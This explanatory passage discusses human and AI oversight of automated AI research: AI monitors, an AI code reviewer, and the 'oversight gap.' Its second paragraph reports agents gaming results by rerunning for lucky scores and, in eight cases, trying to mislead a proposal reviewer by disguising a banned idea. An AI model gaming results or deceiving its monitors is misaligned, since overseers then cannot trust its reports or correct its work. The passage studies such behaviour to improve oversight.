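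There can also be too much readable material for a person to review. At half an hour each, the 1,601 methods would take 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. A reviewer could reasonably look only at the winners, but would then have to trust the process that selected them. To make reviewing easier, Chen and colleagues required agents to write a short paper on each method before seeing any results. One AI monitor checked the code against the rules, and another checked that the paper matched the code.

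Such summaries save time only if they are honest. The monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating. In most of these, the agent repeated runs hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the proposal reviewer, for example by planning to present a banned idea as something generic. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method. The agents' written reasoning helped to expose the cheating, which supports the view that AI systems can leave a better record of their work than human colleagues do. But because agents sometimes tried to mislead the reviewer, a rule that required explanations could not rely on the agent's own explanation alone.

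People can read code and still miss its faults. Station, one of the speedrun agents, discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting called window_size. People had missed the bug for months, although the code was public and contestants were searching it for any possible improvement.

Automated review could catch some of what people miss. An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and a retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. The reviewer is a useful addition to human review, but it is itself an opaque model. If people approve a component because an AI reviewer found no fault with it, the pipeline may be safer but no easier for them to understand.

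Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more code and experiments to review, and by making each decision matter more as progress speeds up. Companies might also employ fewer researchers who can do the reviewing. But automating routine work could give the remaining researchers more time to review.

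There is little data on which effect is larger, or on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies record how researchers spend their time and check how well past reviews worked. They expect the second to take the most effort, but it would be more informative for a legibility rule because it would show whether people who approved a readable component had understood it.

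Outside reviewers also have to contend with redactions. McCandlish defended Anthropic's on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. A company's own staff can have a readable pipeline that no one else is allowed to see, so a legibility rule would also have to specify who gets to read it.
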